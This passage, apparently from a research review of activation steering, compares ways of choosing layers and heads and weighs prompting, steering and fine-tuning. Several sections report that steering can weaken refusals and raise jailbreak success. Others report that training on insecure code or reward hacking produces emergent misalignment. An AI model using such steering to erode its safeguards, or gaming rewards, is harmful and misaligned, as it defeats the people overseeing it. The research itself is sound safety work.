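If P is −0.6 for honest dialogues and 0.4 for deceptive ones, and steering raises P for the honest ones to −0.1, the effect is 0.5. They added up the effects over each run of five neighboring layers and chose the run with the highest total. This gave layers 11 to 15 for deception, and layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. Probes worked best at layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes awareness.

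The test measures how the model judges a dialogue, and steering that changed those judgments often didn't change the model's own writing to match. In one set of high-stakes tests, the effect on its judgments reached 1.34, more than the whole gap between the two kinds of dialogue, but a judge's score for the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The five-layer windows may well overshoot, because Bajwa and Poesio measured the layers one at a time and scaled each push to carry the average activation all the way to the behavior, but then steered all five together. With sycophancy, going from half strength to full strength cut the coherence of the replies from 9.67 to 2.88.

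Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, found a way to use whole replies without having a judge grade each one during the search. They select attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention component of each layer. Take one prompt that asks for an answer in prose and another that asks for it in verse, and save the model's reply to each. Then run the prose prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and calculate

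effect = log p(verse reply) − log p(prose reply)

The heads with the largest effects are the ones to steer. Causal tracing, which was a poor guide to editing facts, also copies activations between runs, but it does so to restore a fact that noise had hidden. This swap pushes the model toward the behavior that steering should produce.

The tests covered refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success only if a judge gave it top marks for the behavior, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many strengths and numbers of heads, 40% of replies succeeded when heads were chosen by their effects, compared with 34% when they were chosen with probes and 27% when they were chosen at random. With difference-in-means vectors alone, the averages were 51%, 37% and 32%, in the same order. A gradient-based estimate of the effects did as well as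 the exact calculation.

The choice of heads didn't always matter. Steering a random 3% of them removed sycophancy from every reply in one test, and on some tasks steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. Verse depended on far fewer heads. On new prompts, the success rate for sycophancy was only 10 to 30%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not compare their method with steering the residual stream at the best layer, so it is unclear whether selecting heads is worth the effort.

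A layer can also look bad because of a small fault in its vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the vector to calculate curvature, which is how abruptly the effect of steering changes when the vector changes slightly. In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes have large effects that differ from input to input. These directions account for only 1 to 5% of a typical vector's squared length, but removing them from the vector improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

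One method for choosing a layer keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in the flattest directions, those with the least curvature, and steers with it at a few candidate layers. At layer 19 of Mistral-7B, the ordinary vector against sycophancy left a word that opens a correction less likely than its opposite, by 0.03. With the flat part alone, the correcting word was more likely, by 0.32. A sweep with the ordinary vector would therefore have rejected this layer. The method still uses a steering test to make the final choice, so curvature does more to improve the vector than to replace the sweep.

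Few of these rules have faced a full sweep:

| Rule | Cost of choosing | Closest comparison with a full search |
|---|---|---|
| Length of connecting lines (Nguyen and colleagues) | No steering tests | 78.9% against 81.3% for a method that learns from steering tests, in about half the time |
| Agreement, then search (Robertson and colleagues) | About 8 graded trials | Nearly the same best score as a 50-trial search of all layers |
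| Five-layer windows (Bajwa and Poesio) | Every layer, with one yes/no answer per test | None on generated text |
| Effect of each head (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) | Two forward passes and one backward pass per example, then a search over strengths | None |
| Curvature (Azizi and colleagues) | About 40 seconds per layer, then a small steering test | None, with three layers tried per behavior and model |
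| The d′ measure (Hundia and colleagues) | 15 runs for the top three layers | 97% of the best improvement on multiple-choice questions |

### What carries over between behaviors and models

Refusal and sycophancy appear in several of these studies, so their best layers can be compared directly:

| Behavior | Model | Best layer | Share of depth | Layers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama 2, three sizes (Ali and colleagues) | Varies with size | About 40% | All |
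| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B (Azizi and colleagues) | 10 | 31% | 10, 16, 20 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B (Azizi and colleagues) | 20 | 71% | 10, 16, 20 |
| Refusal | Mistral-7B (Azizi and colleagues) | 8 | 25% | 8, 10, 12 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 7B (Panickssery and colleagues) | 13 | 41% | All |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B (Azizi and colleagues) | 14 | 44% | 10, 14, 16 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B (Bajwa and Poesio) | 6 to 10 | 19–31% | All, in windows of five |
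| Sycophancy | Mistral-7B (Azizi and colleagues) | 19 | 59% | 19, 20, 21 |

The 40% figure holds across a tenfold range of sizes within Llama 2, but there is little evidence for it in other models. Azizi and colleagues tested the same three layers for refusal on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and got opposite answers about which was best. Their Mistral results are weaker evidence that the best layer varies, because they tested no layer after 12 for refusal and none before 19 for sycophancy.

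The two sycophancy results for Llama-3.1-8B disagree. One was measured on the first word of a reply and the other on the model's verdict on a dialogue, and the vectors also differed. The best layer therefore depends on the combination of model, behavior, vector and test.

Neighboring layers usually behave alike, and this finding has held up better than any claim that one fixed depth is best. In the original sweep, the layers next to 13 worked nearly as well, and Bajwa and Poesio chose windows of layers because the effects they measured spread over several layers. A sweep that skips every second or third layer should therefore find a broad peak, but it may miss the narrow peaks that Robertson and colleagues saw for some concepts.

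Skipping the first few layers is also fairly safe. When Nguyen and colleagues swept the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for conscientiousness, steering the early layers changed almost nothing. Steering layer 15 improved the score, while steering some other layers lowered it below the unsteered model's. The last layers are harder to rule out because steering them can work well when the test calls for a one-word reply. For longer replies, the experimenter should run the sweep on generated text and try several strengths at each layer, even if that leaves time for only a few layers.

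## What else changes when a behavior is pushed?

When experimenters compare steering at different layers, the layer that best produces the target behavior may also be one where steering makes the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to help with a crime. Experimenters find only the side effects they test for, so a method can look safe because the tests left out a problem it causes.

### Steering that weakens refusals

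In 2024 the AI company Anthropic made its model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up one internal feature, a direction that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed with a case study on reducing social bias. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally change others.

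Later researchers found that steering can also weaken a model's refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three open models toward corrigibility (accepting correction from developers), power-seeking or self-awareness. They then sent the models harmful requests, either plainly or with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. These are the average shares of requests that got a harmful answer:

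| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Some losses are much larger than the averages. On Llama, the worst result for any combination of behavior and attack rose from 4.7% to 51.2%. The damage also depends on the attack, so a safety test without jailbreaks can miss nearly all of it. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by only 1.4 percentage points, but raised that of AutoDAN, an automated way of writing jailbreaks, by 36.7 points.

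Steering the two Qwen models away from the same behaviors mostly made them safer, as expected if the effects of steering are linear. But steering Llama in either direction made several attacks more successful, so an experimenter can't assume that reversing the direction of steering reverses its side effects.

The last two columns of the table show attempts to repair the vectors. If r is a direction of length 1 that affects refusals, one can subtract the part of the steering vector v that lies along it:

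v_new = v − (r·v) r

Suppose a model has two numbers per position, the first controlling the target behavior and the second controlling refusals. Adding the vector (4, −3) moves the target by 4 but also weakens refusals by 3. Removing the vector's component along the refusal direction, r = (0, 1), leaves (4, 0), which still moves the target by 4 and doesn't affect refusals. If the target behavior also depended on the second number, this repair would remove some of the intended effect. Experiments on the model are therefore needed to determine whether the harmful part can be separated from the intended effect.

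Earlier research had identified a direction that, when added to a model's activations, makes the model refuse. Removing this direction from the steering vectors helped only a little, probably because refusals depend on several directions. Li and Kasneci instead used gradient descent to find the r that best preserved the probability of refusal words on harmful requests. The repaired vector also had to produce nearly the same text as the original on prompts about the target behavior and avoid causing more refusals of harmless requests.

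Both limits mattered. Without them, the corrigibility vector on Llama raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points. The vectors repaired within these limits kept on average 105% of the original steering effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. To explain the averages above 100%, Li and Kasneci suggest that the harmful part was partly working against the intended effect. Another possible reason is that their general formula stretches the repaired vector back to its original length. In the two-number example, this would turn (4, 0) into (5, 0) and strengthen the effect by a quarter.

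The repair also worked against three kinds of jailbreak it wasn't trained on. Some damage remained on Llama, where the worst result was 8.3%, compared with 4.7% without steering. Refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose up to 3.2 points above the unsteered level. In a test on power-seeking, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success slightly further but more than halved the steering effect. The harmful part is therefore mostly separable, at least for these three behaviors. But the optimization protects only against side effects its training prompts cover, so preventing a different one would require another set of prompts.

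### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning can affect behavior much further from its target. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code, for example by promoting anti-human views. They called this emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, so the effect isn't confined to small open models. Training on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, had a similar effect.

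Harmless training data can also lead to misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and some of the model's later answers were misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model still treats unpopular tastes as a sign of malign intent, which shifts its overall character away from its usual helpfulness.

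The form of a weight change helps explain how this could happen. The strength of a rank-one change along v is a·h, which varies with the input h. Training on code adjusts a and v to make the wanted code more likely. If no training example covers a question about politics, nothing penalizes a large a·h on such a question, so the change may act there at full strength. An experimenter who steers activations can at least switch the vector off for that question.

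In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in refusals. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). After training on the sycophancy data, between 8% and 48% of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded, compared with 61% to 91% after training on the hallucination data. Both sets of results come from the same starting models, so the difference between them is due to the data, even though neither dataset was chosen to teach compliance with harmful requests.

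### Supplying a trait during training so that the weights don't learn it

A developer may need to train on data that contain both something useful and an unwanted trait. One option is to train as usual and then subtract a steering vector for the trait whenever the model runs. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and proposes an alternative called preventative steering. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards.

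It may seem strange to reduce sycophancy by making the model more sycophantic. The reason it can work is that training changes the weights only as far as the remaining error requires. Suppose the data call for a shift of 3 along the sycophancy vector. Let w be the shift that the weights produce and α the strength of the added vector. Training then reduces an error like

½(3 − w − α)²

Without steering, w ends up at 3. With α = 2, the vector supplies most of the shift, so w stops at 1, and only that much sycophancy remains when the developer removes the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise explains that with the vector present, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. In a real network, training can also produce the trait through other directions and layers, so the vector may prevent only part of it.

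Subtracting the vector after training would also cancel the shift of 3, but it would push on every token, including those where the trait plays no part. Preventative steering requires no subtraction while the model is in use. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025), two of the method's developers, also used it when teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless training data. They recommend it because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang and colleagues object that the tests behind this recommendation measured only capability, so they added three tests of refusals.

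MMLU accuracy did hold up in their audit, varying by at most 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength. Refusals changed far more. These are the results for hallucination, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering they tried:

| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, with steering | Hallucination score left, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
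| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering was meant to prevent hallucination but had a much larger effect on refusals, a welcome side effect in this case. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering mainly undid the damage from the hallucination data. This is plausible, but they give no attack results for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether steering restored the original level of refusal or exceeded it.

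For sycophancy, the two safety tests gave conflicting results. On Llama, successful HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench attack success rate ended where it started, but compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

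The audit doesn't show whether steering during training does less harm than steering afterwards. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which showed little of either trait, not from the fine-tuned ones. Coherence stayed above 89% in every case except with the hallucination vector on Llama, where it fell to 40%. A direct test would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model until it showed only as much of the trait as the preventatively steered one, then compare everything else.

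Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with text. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish." to the training prompts and left it out afterwards, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead reduced the capitals but not the Spanish. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow task.

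Several experiments support the explanation that the prompt supplies the trait and so leaves less for the weights to learn. A prompt that described the insecure code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the flaws did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as the plain instruction did, though "You are Alice" was weaker against capitals.

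A prompt is easier to use than a vector because it needs no access to activations, so Tan and colleagues could test it on a commercial model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But the effect of the wording is hard to predict. Prompts that mentioned malice, for example, prevented misalignment better than prompts that mentioned only being evil. The trait also doesn't vanish, and the model may learn to show it only in certain contexts. A later system prompt about the security of its code could still bring out misaligned answers. Inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, but this didn't happen in the smaller Qwen model.

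*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares inoculation prompting with preventative steering in nine training setups and scores both the unwanted trait and the wanted one. Such a comparison needs both scores because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also prevent the unwanted trait.

### What a prompt disturbs

Prompts can also have side effects, even though they don't modify the network. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) added a safety instruction against toxic language to ordinary requests. With two language models as judges, the answers given with the instruction won only 42% and 46% of comparisons against answers given without it. Steering every token against toxicity did about equally badly, with 43% and 45%.

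However, the prompt and steering caused different kinds of damage. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a sharp rise usually means that the text is becoming less fluent. It rose from 23.0 to 23.5 with the prompt and to 41.2 with steering. The prompted answers were therefore still fluent but apparently less helpful. These tests used Gemma 2 2B, and a larger model might be better at following a safety instruction without changing its answers to unrelated questions.

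The wording of a prompt affects both how well it produces the intended behavior and how much it changes other behavior. Yang and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B to work a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. A prompt written by another language model for each concept raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. A fixed template with the concept filled in raised the concept score by only 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Fluency fell by less than 0.02 with either prompt. Comparing steering with a carelessly written prompt may therefore make prompting seem more harmful than it has to be.

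### Intervening only where it is needed

To spare the tokens that need no correction, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that decides how much of the push each token gets. For ordinary steering with a vector v, the new state is

h′ = h + g(h) αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

The gate g is a probe with an output between 0 and 1, trained at each layer to distinguish examples of the unwanted behavior from neutral text. A token gets 88% of the push if θ·h + b is 2 and 5% if it is −3. The researchers needed only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the gates, plus 32 more for the steering vectors.

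In the comparison, each method could raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Within these limits, ordinary difference-in-means steering reduced toxic output from Qwen 2.5 7B from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate reduced it to 9.8%. On Gemma 2 2B, steering reduced toxic output from 18.5% to 4.5%, and adding the gate reduced it to 3.5%. The gate helped because it allowed stronger steering on toxic text for the same amount of damage elsewhere.

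In one example, the gate protected unrelated text but did not reduce the side effects of steering where it was still applied. The researchers used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content and steered a model away from them. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model with ordinary steering drifted into a question about computer programming. With the gate, it continued the story normally, even at twice the steering strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file".

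A gate also adds a sensor, which risks observation spillover. If the probe responds to blunt language as well as toxic language, the gate will also steer blunt but harmless answers. A confidently wrong probe would do more harm than an uninformative one, which, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out, stays near 0.5 everywhere and so steers every token at about half strength.

Eshraghi and colleagues fixed the share of tokens that a method may steer and asked which tokens it should choose. Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose activations are furthest from the wanted behavior. The other gate also keeps track of recent tokens, and steers the current one with probability

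p = p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē

where e is how far the current token falls short of a target level, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other terms are constants. With p₀ = 0.3, κ_p = 0.1 and κ_i = 0.4, a brief dip with e = 1 and ē = 0.1 gives a probability of 0.44. If the shortfall has lasted long enough for ē to reach 1 as well, the probability is 0.8. The gate therefore spends more of its allowance on passages that keep drifting away from the target.

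Steering Gemma 2 2B against toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 30.2 when half the tokens were chosen at random, but only to 23.9 with this gate. In separate tests on fear and sadness, steering about half the tokens gave roughly 90% of the effect of steering all of them. The choice of tokens mattered most when only a few could be steered, and in that case both gates produced two to three times the effect of random choice.

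A gate that reacts to its own effects can in principle oscillate. The researchers used a linear model of the response to prove that their gate is stable if the correction for one token's error is no larger than the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, and if κ_i is not too large. The proof doesn't cover the full nonlinear model, but these conditions give a starting point for choosing the constants.

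Judges also preferred answers from both gates to unsteered ones 51 to 57% of the time. Yang and colleagues likewise found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so they probably came from what the vector represents rather than from just any small disturbance.

One can also limit an intervention to certain parts of the network. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into small weight changes in individual attention heads and MLP neurons. For each component, they calculate the cosine similarity c between the steering vector and the component's average output. The size of the edit is

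λ = sign(c) × max(|c| − τ, 0) / ρ

where τ is a threshold and ρ controls the overall strength. With both set to 0.2, a head with a similarity of 0.5 gets an edit of 1.5, one at −0.3 gets −0.5, and one at 0.1 is too weakly related to the behavior to get any.

The edit is the rank-one matrix λ v kᵀ, where v is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The vector k points along Wᵀv, where W is the component's weight matrix, so k·h is proportional to what the component already writes along v for the input h. The edit therefore strengthens a head's contribution to refusing only on inputs where the head was already making one.

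After the edits, Llama-2-7B refused 88% of jailbreak attempts, up from 50%. It also refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that cautious models often refuse, up from 60%. When ordinary steering was set to a strength that gave the same 66% rate, the model refused only 61% of the jailbreaks. A version without the threshold, which edited every component, refused almost no jailbreaks and lost most of its other abilities.

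Even selective edits can lower a model's accuracy on other tasks. Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0% on Llama-2-7B and from 51.8% to 35.7% on the 70-billion-parameter version. On a newer Qwen model that also handles images, it barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.0%, while refusals of jailbreaks rose from 74% to 98%. The size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on the model.

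### Side effects at equal effect

Finding out whether prompts, steering or weight changes have the least spillover would require adjusting all three until they had the same effect on the target behavior, then comparing everything else. Sun and colleagues did something close to the reverse for steering and weight edits, but did not test prompts. At similar accuracy on unrelated tasks, their weight edits stopped more jailbreaks than steering did. Full fine-tuning on the same small dataset often made the model refuse harmless requests, while a rank-one LoRA hardly changed the model.

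Yang and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, with 23 methods that include prompts, steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They plot effect against side effects at many strengths instead of matching the methods exactly. But in their results for Gemma-2-2B, four methods happen to have similar effects on the concept score:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
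|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| RePS (steering trained on preferences) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| FLAS (a network computes the push from a description) | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The prompt did the least damage here, LoRA did more, and steering did the most. AxBench also found that strong steering makes models worse at following instructions. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including changes in mathematics, social bias and refusals, on two Gemma models. On both models, every steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also had larger side effects. The best steering methods did achieve stronger effects than the prompt could, which may justify some damage if the behavior matters enough.

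This ranking may not hold for other tasks or settings. The task suits prompts because chat models already mention concepts on request. It also makes some loss of relevance hard to avoid, since success can mean bringing volcanoes into an answer about train timetables. All the single-layer methods acted at layer 20, with no search for a better one, although the best layer often varies between concepts. The average weights all eleven side effects equally, but a hospital and a games company would care about very different ones.

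Comparing the methods at more closely matched strengths would not be hard, because steering vectors and weight changes can both be scaled. Researchers could measure how far a good prompt moves the target behavior, scale the vector and the weight change until each moves it equally far, and run all three through the same tests of ability and refusals, including jailbreaks.

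## Which method wins in direct comparisons?

Most recent comparisons of prompting, steering and fine-tuning build on the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). In its task, which Yang and colleagues later used, a model has to work a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answers. The researchers tested two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Methods that need training data had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

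A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any of them is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that is full of apple trees but ignores the request scores 0.

The comparison included representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which keeps the weights fixed and trains a small change to the activations. In LoReFT that change varies with the input, while ReFT-r1 trains a single steering vector. The comparison also included sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. To steer with a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter picks a feature whose label matches the concept.

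| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
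| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting has the best average by a wide margin, but its lead comes from the larger model. Prompting and LoReFT practically tied on Gemma-2-2B. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, prompting's score rose by about 50% and LoReFT's by only about 8%. The larger model is presumably better at following instructions, which helps prompting most.

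In each model, difference in means and ReFT-r1 both did better at a layer a little before the middle of the network than at one about three quarters of the way through. On the larger model, difference in means scored twice as high at the earlier layer. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but the layer is more likely than the list to explain the gap, because prompting scored nearly the same on both lists for a given model.

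The choice of layer affects the ranking. LoRA beats ReFT-r1 on average, but at the earlier layers one trained vector matched LoRA on the smaller model and slightly beat it on the larger one.

Because more strength always cost instruction-following, the score also depends on how carefully the experimenter looks for the best compromise.

### Better vectors, different rankings

The poor result for sparse autoencoders was a surprise, because Anthropic had used one to find the feature behind its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributed the result partly to the many features that respond to a concept but have little effect on what the model writes. It gave each feature an output score, which measures how well the words that the logit lens reads from the feature match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while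 those that merely responded to the right words were fairly ineffective. A feature that is good for detecting a concept may therefore be poor for steering it, as is also true of layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen published a fuller rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026, which used new labels for the features. AxBench had relied on labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written feature descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead recorded how often each feature was active in individual posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. They then looked for features whose activity matched users' tags, such as "baseball". After dropping rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

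To steer, they hold the feature's activation z at a chosen value α. This amounts to

h′ = h + (α − z) d

where d is the feature's direction. If α is 200 and the feature is already active at 150, the push is only 50. Holding a feature at a fixed value is thus a simple kind of closed-loop control.

On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, with scores around 0.6. This would move sparse autoencoders from last place to the middle of the ranking, still well behind prompting. The improvement also appeared at layer 17, which the researchers had not used to tune their method. When they used 100 random features with the old labels, they got scores about as low as AxBench had reported, so the original result holds for features chosen that way.

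I'd put less weight on the tie with LoRA.

Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train it on their new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because a concept like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatically generated description, and LoRA might have improved too. They also tested only concepts for which they had already found a promising feature, whereas a developer starts with a behavior and may not find a feature for it. They could not get feature steering to work well on Llama-3.1-8B. They call feature steering a controlled form of damage that is more useful for research than in products.

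Christopher Potts, an AxBench co-author, responded in June 2026 with an annotated rap song, *Methodological disaster zone*. In the notes, Potts estimates that training Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders used in these tests, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing time. Potts argues that training thousands of tiny supervised models is in many ways cheaper than training one large autoencoder.

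Better training has improved steering more than better labels have. In AxBench, methods such as ReFT-r1 were trained to make text containing the concept more probable. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains on pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. RePS makes the model favor the reply with the concept under positive steering and the reply without it under negative steering. It beat the older training objective on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, whether used to train steering vectors, ReFT or LoRA. It also substantially narrowed the gap with prompting, though prompting still performed better.

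Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. Yang and colleagues found this for the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which learns to copy a prompt's effect on the activations. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2. But like the other steering methods that had stronger effects than the prompt, it also had larger side effects, which averaged 12% of each measure's range. So whether steering is now better than prompting depends on how much one cares about mathematics, refusals and other things AxBench doesn't measure.

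### Broad traits and exact wording

An average over hundreds of concepts can hide large differences between kinds of behavior. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) groups its targets into three levels of specificity. In one example, the broadest target is for the model to be more redundant, the middle one is for it to do this by immediately paraphrasing itself, and the most specific is for its answer to contain the characters "(i.e.,". The benchmark has eight targets per level in each of three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), with 70 training examples for each target.

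The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model rated concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again the harmonic mean. These are averages over the three domains and three models:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
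| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, both kinds of steering did about as well as a plain instruction. A prompt with three examples did better on average, though on Gemma-2-9B all the methods scored about the same. For exact wording, prompting did as well as it had for broad traits, but RePS's score fell by more than half, and difference in means was hardly better than doing nothing. Stronger steering often damaged the text without producing the required words.

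The same pattern appeared when researchers tried to replace prompts with vectors, but tuning may partly explain the collapse. Billa could redirect a text from London to Paris at a late layer of Gemma but not at a middle one, so changing one word may require a different layer from changing personality. Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the best settings for every target, particularly the specific ones.

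Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors. They computed each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts simply told the same model who it was before asking the question. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
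|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A Marie Curie vector may change the tone of an answer without adding any physics or biography. The model has this knowledge, since a prompt with her name brings it out, but it is hard to retrieve with one constant vector. In formatting tasks, steering produced double spacing easily, but capital letters were often harder to produce by steering than by prompting.

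Steering and prompting nearly tie in the first two rows, but the steered answers were lower in quality. Across all trials, they averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. However, Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, and both scores approached zero at the high end. If the averages include those trials, they overstate how much steering reduces quality at a sensible strength.

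They also tested whether the separation between the positive and negative examples predicts which behaviors a vector can produce. It did not, as its correlation with the trait score across the 50 behaviors was −0.05. This doesn't contradict the d′ measure from earlier, which uses separation to choose between layers for one behavior.

### Whether the contests are fair

Single-layer steering depends heavily on the choice of layer, and most of these studies fixed the layer in advance. Bas and Novak used the same layer for all 50 behaviors. Yang and colleagues used layer 20. In the smaller Gemma model, that is the later of the two layers AxBench tested, and difference in means scored 0.178 there, compared with 0.297 at the earlier layer.

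Restricting a method to one layer can make it perform much worse, as the two versions of Heyman and Vandeputte's method show. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, the version that acts only at layer 20 raised the concept rating by 0.78 and lowered fluency by 0.38, while the all-layer version raised the concept rating by 1.31 and lowered fluency by 0.07. LoRA often has a similar advantage over a single vector because it acts at more layers. In the RePS experiments, for example, LoRA and ReFT acted at four layers.

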